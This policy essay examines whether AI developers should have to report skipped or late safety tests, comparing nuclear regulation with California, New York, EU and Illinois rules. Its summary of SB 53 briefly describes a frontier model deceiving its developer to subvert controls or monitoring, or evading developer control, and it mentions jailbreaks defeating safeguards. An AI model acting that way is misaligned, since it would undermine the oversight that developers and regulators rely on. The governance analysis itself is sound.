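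Anthropic has since expanded its internal reporting process. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously report possible noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. In early 2026 the company added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Under the version effective from July 2026, staff can also report to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. The company must investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches, document its findings and protect the person who reported. The board receives a quarterly update that also covers unconfirmed reports.

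If Anthropic confirms a breach and considers it a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may provide public notice". The process does not include notifying a regulator, although Anthropic handles its legal duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. The company also promises an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, and its periodic Risk Reports must discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described earlier. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

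OpenAI's staff can also raise concerns about breaches, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the company's framework guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. At both companies, an employee's report of a missed test could go no further than the company.

According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, developers that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they place a model on the market. The office can therefore notice a missing report, but it would have more trouble noticing that one test in a report was unfinished or had been run on an older checkpoint, unless the developer said so.

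Like the voluntary arrangements, a duty to report lapses would rely on the developer to come forward, and a company willing to hide a skipped test might also ignore the duty. But a mandatory rule would make silence about a lapse, which is now usually lawful, an offence that an employee could expose or an auditor could find. The duty would probably work best on companies that mean to comply but would otherwise persuade themselves that a lapse was too small to mention.

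### How many reports the rule would produce

The main practical objection is that trivial reports would take up safety staff's time and bury the important ones. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty can burden both companies and authorities, especially if officials have to read every report. How serious the problem would be depends on the number of reports, and a rough calculation can put limits on that number.

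*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* counted 12 companies with published frameworks in May 2025. The other inputs below are assumptions. The lowest number of checks per release matches OpenAI's three fields of testing plus a safeguards test and a system card. The working time is based on the NRC's estimate of 50 hours for a written report.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
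| Developers covered | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Releases per developer each year | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Checks per release | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of checks that lapse | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Reports a year | 12 | 96 | 960 |
| Hours of work a year | 600 | 4,800 | 48,000 |

In the middle case, the whole industry would file 96 reports a year (12 × 8 × 10 × 10%), or about two a week. Writing them would take a total of two or three full-time employees across the 12 companies. When the NRC relaxed its own rule, it expected to eliminate nearly three times as many reports.

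Anthropic's disclosure provides a rough check on these figures. The company found four shortfalls in about a year, so 12 developers with the same record would file 48 reports. Only one shortfall was about timing, so a rule limited to late tests would have led to 12 reports. But Anthropic counted its own shortfalls, and some cover several evaluations, so the true number of lapses may have been higher.

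The high case, about 18 reports a week, would be a burden for a small agency. But it assumes that developers miss a fifth of their checks, which would give the regulator good reason to want the reports. The count would be higher if the law treated every minor update as a release. A regulator could limit the paperwork by accepting one report per release that lists all its lapses, which would cap the high case at 240 reports a year.

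## The case for reporting only lapses that a late test does not clear

A lawmaker could apply the 2001 nuclear exemption to AI almost word for word. A developer would not have to report a missed test if the model later passed it, but would still have to report it if the model failed or nobody ever ran the test. No one in AI policy appears to have advocated this version so far, and it is an inference from the nuclear rule.

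A related paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), argues that companies should tell approved government bodies what a model can do before and after they add safeguards. This would give officials test results, but not notice of missed tests.

The exemption would apply only to tests. If a developer posts a system card a month late, there is no test result that could clear the lapse, so lawmakers would have to decide separately whether developers must report late publication.

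### Why a pass might be enough

A model's weights stay the same unless somebody changes them, so if the version on sale passes a test on day 20, it would almost certainly have passed the same test on day 0. In this respect, a late pass is better evidence about a model than about a pump, which may have an intermittent fault. The inference holds only if the developer tests the version it originally released. If the developer tightened the model's safeguards on day 10, a pass on day 20 would not show that the original release was safe.

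The exemption would also cut the number of reports. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, the industry would file 96 lapse reports a year. If all 96 concerned late tests, and one late test in fifty revealed a dangerous capability, the exemption would leave about two reports, plus any about tests that were never run. Officials could read each one closely, and each would concern a model that had failed a required test or had not been given one.

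The exemption would also give the developer a reason to finish the late test quickly, since a good result in time would let it avoid the report. Under the strict rule, it must report the lapse however quickly it finishes the test. Reporting rules can also create bad incentives. When the NRC revised its rule in 2000, one commenter argued that having to report accidental starts of safety systems gave plants an incentive to disable those systems. The agency kept the reports but expected its less burdensome option of reporting by telephone to reduce any such incentive.

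The AI exemption has its own bad incentive. A developer that expects to pass could release every model first and test it afterwards, and it would have nothing to report as long as the results were good. The NRC designed its leniency for mistakes. Generic Letter 87-09, in which the NRC first offered plants extra time for missed tests, covered intervals "inadvertently exceeded". The technical specifications that the NRC published for Crystal River 3, a Florida reactor, said that staff should not use the extra time as an "operational convenience".

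Those specifications also covered tests due before a particular step, such as bringing the reactor to power after refuelling. These tests are closer to pre-deployment checks than monthly pump tests are. Staff had to meet all the applicable test requirements before taking the reactor into a new operating state, and could use the extra time only if they discovered afterwards that they had missed one.

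An AI developer usually knows on release day that a test is unfinished. A rule modeled closely on the nuclear approach might therefore exempt only tests that the developer forgot or wrongly believed it had completed. Exempting deliberate delays as well would go further than the nuclear precedent supports.

### A test finished on day 20

Suppose a developer releases a model on day 0, knowing that a promised test of its ability to help with cyberattacks is unfinished. Staff finish the test on day 20. Assume that the exemption covers deliberate delays and gives the developer 30 days from release to finish the test. Assume also that under either rule the developer has 15 days to report, the period California's SB 53 allows for most critical safety incidents.

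| What happens | Strict rule | Rule with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes on day 20 | Report the lapse by day 15, then add the result | No report |
| The model fails on day 20 | Report the lapse by day 15, then add the result | Report by day 35, treating the model as unsafe since day 0 |
| Nobody runs the test | Report the lapse by day 15 | Report by day 45, treating the model as unsafe since day 0 |

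If the model passes the late test, the company has to report a delay that turned out to be harmless under the strict rule, but not under the exemption. If the model fails, the regulator may find out 20 days later under the exemption than under the strict rule, and by then the model may have been on sale for five weeks. Requiring companies to report a failed test within 24 hours would narrow the gap, because the regulator would know by day 21.

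The presumption that the model was unsafe from day 0 follows the nuclear practice of dating a fault from the day the late test was due. The company would have to review 20 days of use, for example by searching its records for customers who had sought help with an attack. It could rebut the presumption with firm evidence. If it showed that the model failed only because of a tool added on day 12, the unsafe period would begin that day.

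If nobody runs the test, the outcome depends on the 30-day limit. Without a limit, a company could call the test pending indefinitely. Nuclear plants have less room to do this because they must report within 60 days. If the company in the AI example had 60 days to report, it would have its result 40 days before the deadline, and the regulator might hear nothing in the meantime.

The length of the limit is a matter of judgement. Nuclear plants once had 24 hours or the test's normal interval, whichever was shorter, to make up a missed test. The Technical Specification Task Force, an industry group, proposed in *Missed Surveillance Requirements* to allow whichever was longer, with a risk evaluation for any delay beyond 24 hours. Crystal River 3 adopted the longer limit, counted from the discovery of the missed test, but its staff were still expected to run the test at the first reasonable opportunity.

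A test tied to a model launch has no normal interval, so an AI rule would need to set the extra time for a late test as a fixed number of days, perhaps different for a set of automated questions and a laboratory study. The rule could also adopt the consequence used at Crystal River 3, where staff had to treat equipment as out of order if they had not tested it by the end of the extra time. An AI developer that missed its deadline would then have to treat the model as dangerous, and either withdraw it or add the safeguards that a dangerous model needs.

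### What counts as a pass

The exemption works in nuclear plants partly because staff can usually tell whether equipment has passed. When a laboratory tests charcoal from an emergency air filter, it measures how much methyl iodide, a gas that can carry radioactive iodine, gets through. The filter fails if more gets through than the specifications allow. NRC inspectors check that a test's acceptance criteria are clear and match the plant's design calculations.

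Many AI evaluations end in a judgement rather than a clear pass or fail. At OpenAI, for example, advisers weigh all the evidence when automated scores leave doubt. Testers may conclude only that they cannot rule a capability out. A company that had to report only failures would have a reason to treat such a result as a pass. It could also repeat a test with slightly different settings until the score fell below the threshold.

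Even a clear score may not show what the company tested. Bowen and colleagues found that leading developers rarely evaluate a model both with and without its safeguards, use methods that are not standardised, and often publish results too vague to guide policy. A model might pass a test with its safeguards working and fail the same test once someone jailbreaks it.

One fix is to require the developer to write down the pass mark before it releases the model. The document would name the test, the model version, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts allowed and the score that counts as a failure. If experts have to interpret the result, the document could also name who will judge it and what evidence would count as a failure. The developer would file the document with the regulator or an auditor so that nobody could change it after seeing the result.

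Some results would still fall between a pass and a failure. When reporting depends on engineering judgement, NRC policy is that a plant in doubt should report. An AI rule could do the same by exempting only clear passes. Developers would then gain much less from interpreting an unclear result in their favour, though they would also file more reports in fields where tests are least precise.

### How often models pass late tests

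The NRC gave plants extra time because the most probable result of any test is that the equipment works. Nobody has established a comparable pass rate for late AI tests, and public incident records are unlikely to supply one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts AI failures into six classes and finds that evaluation failures made up only 10 per cent of incidents, the lowest share. It attributes this partly to undercounting, since such failures rarely surface as reportable incidents.

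The exemption requires an actual pass, so it might seem not to matter how often other models pass. But no test catches every dangerous model, and a pass is less reassuring if danger was likely to begin with. Suppose a test catches four out of five dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If one model in 100 is dangerous, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is about one in 500:

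(0.01 × 0.2) ÷ (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

If one model in five is dangerous, the chance after a pass is about one in 21:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%

The figures are invented, but they show why a regulator could sensibly ignore late passes in an industry where failures are rare and still want them reported where failures are common. The base rate also affects how risky it is to leave an untested model on sale until day 20.

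Nuclear practice is stricter about equipment with no record of passing a particular test. The NRC's *Applicability of SR 3.0.3 to SRs that Have Never Been Performed* (2009) is a case study attached to the summary of a meeting with an industry group, not a rule. It concludes that a plant may use the extra time for a test it has never run only if staff have a reasonable expectation, based on evidence, that the equipment will pass. The example is an untested electrical contact in a relay whose adjoining contacts staff had tested. The plant loses the extra time if staff no longer have that expectation while waiting to run the test.

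A smaller copy of a model that has already passed resembles the untested contact, because its developer has good evidence about a closely related model. A new flagship model is a harder case, because its predecessor's pass is weak evidence about any new abilities. Lawmakers could exempt only models for which the developer had recorded why it expected a pass. If early results on day 8 looked bad, the developer would have to report at once instead of waiting for the full test.

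Another fix is to require developers to keep an internal record of every late test, including those the model passed, and open it to audit, much like a nuclear plant's corrective action programme. Each entry could give the date the test was due, the date staff finished it, the version tested, the pass mark and the result. After a few years, the regulator could use the number of late tests that models had passed to decide whether to keep the exemption.

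Such a record is useful only if somebody reads it. The NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), an inspection procedure in force since July 2026, requires at least 30 to 35 samples of maintenance and surveillance testing a year for most sites, and budgets 181 to 207 hours of work per site. The same effort at 12 AI developers would take 2,172 to 2,484 hours, a little more than one full-time inspector works in a year. Companies could also send the regulator a yearly total of their late tests, which would reveal habitual lateness that the exemption would otherwise hide between audits.

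### When nobody can recall the model

If a nuclear plant's equipment fails a late test, staff can repair it or shut the reactor down. A company that runs a model on its own computers can similarly withdraw the model, restrict it to trusted customers or strengthen its safeguards. The company cannot take back instructions that the model gave someone on day 7, but it can stop the model from giving them on day 20 and may be able to find out who received them.

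An open-weight developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. If the model fails its late test on day 20, the developer can remove the files from its own site, but anyone who has already copied them can keep running the model without the developer's safeguards. They can also train it further, so even a pass on day 20 is weaker evidence about what the model may do later. The deadline for the late test does little good for these releases, because the harm may already be irreversible by then.

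The simplest fix is to exclude open-weight releases from the exemption, so that their developers must report every late test, whatever the result. Under the example's 15-day deadline, however, the report could still arrive after thousands of downloads. To be useful, a notice would have to reach the regulator before publication, while somebody could still ask the developer to wait. Lawmakers could go further and prohibit publication until the test is complete, as Crystal River 3's specifications did for tests due before start-up, but that would be a condition of release rather than just a reporting rule.

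## The case for publication, audit and penalties instead

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all written rules for frontier developers, but none appears to require a separate report when a developer skips a promised test and no harm follows. They rely on some mix of published documents, bans on false statements, independent audits and fines. Supporters of this approach can argue that skipping a promised test already breaks a rule, so the authorities mainly need ways to detect and punish it.

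### Why a lapse report might be unnecessary

Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, then releases one without running the test. Its published framework contains the promise, and its system card describes the tests that staff did run, so anyone who compares the two can see that the cyberattack test is missing. If the company claims that it ran the test, it has made a false statement. If it says nothing, an official can ask about the test, an auditor can look for the records, and the authorities can fine the company for departing from its framework.

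Publication also reaches more people than a report to a regulator. California and New York both exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws. If lapse reports were also exempt, only a few officials would see them, not the outside researchers best able to judge a missing test. Researchers, journalists, customers and rival developers can all read a system card.

This approach also needs less from the state, which doesn't have to staff an office to read lapse reports or decide which ones deserve a reply. The developer pays for the documents, and the state acts only when somebody finds a problem.

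### Standards that go out of date

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, argues that fixed government standards for AI would become outdated too quickly. Suppose a law names a set of biology questions as the official test for dangerous knowledge. Two years later, every new model may answer nearly all of them correctly, so the test would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. Developers would still have to run it, and some might use it in place of better tests.

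Nuclear regulators can write specific tests into each plant's licence because a pump's design may stay the same for decades. California chose not to specify tests for AI. In July 2025 an analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. The bill required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

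Even a law without fixed tests can become outdated. SB 53 applies to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. It therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. The EU code addresses this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, which leaves developers and officials to work out what that means at any given time.

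The argument is strong against a law that names particular tests, but much weaker against a duty to report missed checks. That duty can refer to whatever the developer's current framework promises, so it changes when the framework does. A reporting rule might also need a legal minimum set of tests to stop developers from promising less, and the argument has more force against that minimum. Lawmakers could let an agency revise it every year, although even then it might lag behind the newest models.

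### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, so failing to keep a commitment in it can be illegal.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card containing this information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

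Developers have to report to the state when a "critical safety incident" occurs. The law defines this as any of four events:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

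A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

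Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A skipped test that leads to no harm fits none of the four categories. Legislators had considered a broader definition, but a change to the bill limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

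The state may still hear about a skipped test from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a suspected violation to the Attorney General. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and skipping a test that the developer promised in its framework could qualify. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These rules do not require anyone to report a skipped test to the state.

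A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement, and failing to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring a case.

### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

New York came closer to requiring reports of failed safeguards. An earlier version of the RAISE Act listed the critical failure of technical or administrative controls among the incidents developers would have to report. A required safety test is arguably an administrative control, so skipping one might have counted.

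The final act does not include that item. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53.

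The deletion may have mattered less for skipped tests than it seems. Under the earlier text, on the New York State Senate's website, such an event counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A company that skipped a test and saw nothing go wrong could have argued it had no such evidence. The item would have applied more clearly to a safeguard that failed in use, such as a filter that stopped blocking requests for help with weapons.

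The earlier text also required developers to write their safety protocols in enough detail for a third party to readily determine whether the developers had followed them. The final text requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, but it omits the third-party requirement. This omission could matter more for missed checks, because nobody can tell whether a developer missed a check if its commitment was vague.

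Legislators did win a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. The final act gives developers 72 hours from when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They also left New York without the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

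The act might allow New York to require lapse reports without another law. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include sending frameworks to the office and sharing information after a critical safety incident. Reporting missed checks would be a new kind of duty, and a developer might challenge it in court, but the wording is broad enough to make such a regulation plausible.

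### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, document their work and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties, but signing and following it is not conclusive proof. CSET describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

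Under the code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. By the time of release, it must give the EU's AI Office a model report, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. If it used no independent outside evaluator, it must explain why the code allowed that. An official reading the report can therefore see that an outside test is missing and judge the reason.

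The developer can send the model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay. The interim report has to explain why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The extension applies only to the report, so the developer must still complete the full risk assessment before release.

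The code also requires developers to track departures from their own frameworks. At least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, a developer must assess how well it has kept to its framework, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence has been or will be materially undermined. If the findings suggest a risk of further departures, it must plan a remedy.

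The measure on notifying the AI Office requires developers to send the framework and any updates within five business days, but does not mention the assessment. A company could therefore record a skipped test without having to send that record to the AI Office. The office may still find out, because developers must keep a record of their main decisions and show it to the office on request. If a company changes its framework because of the lapse, it must also send the office a log explaining how and why.

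Serious incidents have separate deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A skipped test that caused no harm would not trigger any of these deadlines.

### Illinois SB 315 and the annual audit

Illinois has added the missing outside check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and annual audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

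The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The audit must evaluate "substantial compliance" with the act and the company's internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, so investigators could consult it long after a release.

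Two law firms give different accounts of how much of the audit report the state receives. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer publishes a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit and gives the state a copy of the report on request. According to Greenberg Traurig, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state within those 30 days. Both accounts could be correct if the state receives the redacted version automatically and can ask for the full one. The difference matters because a high-level summary could easily leave out a missed test.

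Illinois uses New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The incident categories that Greenberg Traurig lists closely resemble California's and do not include missed tests. Fines also match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Who hears about a skipped test

The table shows how all four sets of rules apply to the same case, in which a large developer skips a test it promised in its framework, releases the model, and nothing goes wrong.

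| Rules | Who must the developer tell that it skipped the test, and when? | How might others find out? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | The transparency report, due by release, may show a gap, or an employee may tell the Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody, unless the state adds a duty by regulation | The transparency report, due by release, may show a gap |
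| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | No separate notice; the company must record the departure in its own assessment within 12 months | The AI Office may notice a gap in the model report, due by release or up to 15 business days later, or may ask for records |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Apparently nobody at the time | An auditor may find it at the next annual audit, and the company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report |

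Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expect the three state laws to work as a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate nationwide. If so, most large American developers will soon publish a report at every release and undergo an audit every year, but they will still have no duty to promptly report a harmless lapse to anyone.

### What publication can miss

Even a system card published on time may not show that a test is missing. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize the assessments it conducted under its framework, but not to list those it planned and never ran. A careful reader will notice the gap if the developer promised four named tests in its framework and described three in its report, but the same report will look complete if the developer promised only "appropriate evaluations".

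The ban on misleading statements helps only partly. A company that falsely claims to have finished every promised test has probably broken it, but one that accurately describes three tests and omits the fourth has a better defence, especially as the ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith. The law also allows summaries and redactions, which leave outsiders less to compare with the framework.

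Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring the transparency report to state, for each promised test, the version tested, the date staff finished, and whether the test was complete at release. A skipped test would then be listed as incomplete in a public document. This would provide most of a lapse report's benefits without a separate filing, and a developer that falsified an entry would clearly be making a false statement.

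Such a list would not catch a mistake the company discovered later. Suppose staff learn in June that the test in May's report used an older checkpoint. The May report was honest when the company published it, so the law would also have to require the company to correct the list by a deadline. The two approaches would then differ mainly in whether the company tells the public or the regulator first.

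### What an annual audit can miss

An auditor can look at records that outsiders never see, including test logs and internal messages. The main weakness of audits is delay. Suppose a developer skips a test and releases the model on 10 January 2028, and the auditor delivers the year's report on 31 December. If the company takes the full 30 days to publish its summary, the public could first learn of the lapse 386 days after release. Under a 15-day reporting deadline, the regulator would know by 25 January.

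A January release is close to the worst case. If a developer releases models evenly through the year and receives the audit at the end, the average wait is about six months, plus up to 30 days for the summary. A developer that makes eight releases a year, as in the middle case of the earlier estimate, would release about four more models in those six months, and the same fault in its release schedule could affect all of them.

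Whether an auditor finds the lapse also depends on how many tests the audit examines. The middle case assumed eight releases with ten checks each, or 80 checks a year for one company. An auditor who picks 20 of them at random has a 25 per cent chance of examining the one that lapsed. If eight of the 80 lapsed, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 91 per cent:

1 − (60 × 59 × … × 53) ÷ (80 × 79 × … × 73) ≈ 0.91

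Sampling is therefore good at exposing a habit of late testing but poor at finding a single skipped test. Eighty checks are few enough for an auditor to examine them all, and a law could require that. The law would also have to require the auditor to list every lapse, because a company can be in substantial compliance even if it missed one important test.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would make outside checks more frequent for the biggest companies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, the bill would require annual audits of large developers. The largest, about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment. A verifier already working inside the company could notice a skipped test within days.

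The bill would replace the transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules in the three state laws. It would require developers to report some harmless events within 72 hours, including any loss of control of a model, but not missed tests. Verifiers would have to refer matters to the government under the bill's emergency powers, but these deal with imminent catastrophic risk, so a skipped test with no sign of danger would be unlikely to qualify. The analysis also criticises the bill because the office that receives incident reports would have no power to demand documents.

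### Whether fines deter skipped tests

Publication and audit deter breaches only if companies face consequences when caught. The smallest company that SB 53 treats as large earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If the state found and fined one skipped test in ten, the expected fine for skipping a test would be at most $100,000. Delaying a release by one day to finish the test could cost more. Even if the delay reduced that day's revenue by only a tenth, the company would lose about $140,000.

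The calculation leaves out bad publicity, lost customers and the possibility of several violations at once. A company that skips a test and lies about it could face one penalty for breaking its framework and another for the false statement. A developer that depends on business or government customers may lose much more from the damage to its reputation than from the fine. Even so, fines at this level are unlikely to make up for a low chance of discovery.

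Experience with enforcement is limited. California's law, SB 53, has applied only since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws come into force a year later. Critics outside the government were the first to allege a breach of SB 53, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This is partly how the system is supposed to work, since publication gives outsiders something to check, but critics cannot bring a case themselves and have to persuade the Attorney General to act.

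Fines may also discourage companies from reporting lapses. If skipping a promised test is already a violation, a company that reports the lapse gives evidence against itself, so it may prefer to read its promise narrowly and say nothing. US nuclear plants report breaches of their licences despite this problem, but AI developers have far more room to dispute what they promised. To reduce the fear of reporting, the EU code states that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

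US aviation goes further. People who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always escape discipline, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An AI law could waive the fine for a lapse that a company reports on time, and impose separate fines for the lapse and for hiding it. If California's cap applied to each fine, a company that reported on time would pay nothing, and one caught hiding a lapse could pay up to $2 million. The waiver would need an exception for deliberate or repeated lapses, or companies could skip tests without being fined as long as they reported doing so.

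## What late and missing safety reports have revealed

The case for lapse reports depends partly on whether a model is more likely to be dangerous when one of its safety checks was late or missing. The known cases are mostly reassuring. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI and Google published at least four safety documents after releasing the products they covered. Neither company reported in any of these documents a danger level at which its own framework barred release or called for stronger safeguards, though Google disclosed in one that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning about cyberattacks. But outsiders found these cases by noticing that a document was absent, so the record can't show how often a missed check hides a danger.

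### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

The earliest known missed review involved GPT-4, which Microsoft tried on Bing search users in India before its partner OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. According to a New Yorker investigation, relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

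Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied to the New York Times that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, and confirmed that they had only after the New Yorker published its findings.

OpenAI's own directors therefore had no reliable way to learn that a partner had skipped an agreed review. A reporting duty might have helped, but a law that applied only to developers might not have covered the lapse, because OpenAI built the model and Microsoft released it to users.

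### GPT-4o and the single week of testing

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and staff ran the framework's tests in one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," an anonymous source said in the Washington Post's account, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

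A member of the testing team, also anonymous, said the week was "squeezed" but long enough to finish every test. The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but promised more time in future.

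If that account is right, no test was missed or late, so a reporting rule based on dates would not have caught the rushed week. Such a rule might encourage more rushed testing, because a company can avoid a late test either by hurrying it or by postponing the launch.

The system card came out on 8 August, 87 days after the launch on 13 May. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other fields, and its framework at the time allowed it to release a model with those ratings.

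### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It published the system card 22 days later, according to TIME, and said it had tested the tool rigorously. In the card, OpenAI rated the tool's overall risk "medium", one level below the one that would have barred release. It also warned that several biology tests indicated its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Although the tool had passed, anyone deciding how closely to watch the next release would have wanted that warning promptly.

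GPT-4.1 followed in April 2025 without a system card. OpenAI argued that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. A spokesperson also pointed CyberScoop to the Preparedness Framework, which prioritizes releases that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address.

OpenAI had some basis for saying that it had missed nothing, because in the 2023 White House commitments companies promised reports only for models more powerful than the existing frontier. But OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had found some risks below the danger threshold. Fortune pointed out that without a report, it was unclear whether GPT-4.1 posed greater risks. One critic told CyberScoop that OpenAI's position was consistent but made little sense for a model that it presented as GPT-4o's successor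 and that businesses would use widely.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details, and did not answer the magazine's questions about whether a card existed. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, which include disclosing a model's capabilities and risk assessments. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI still had not released a safety report, although xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch.

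### How Google documented Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented delay is that of the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 and described as its most capable model. On 2 April a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the model had no safety report, or model card, because it was an "experimental" release. Google planned to collect feedback from a limited launch and publish the card with the finished product. But TIME reports that the company had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

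Google published the first *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card listed tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results for dangerous capabilities. Google promised a separate report "soon", and the results appeared on 28 April, 34 days after release.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A critical capability level is the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each critical level to give itself time to prepare. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

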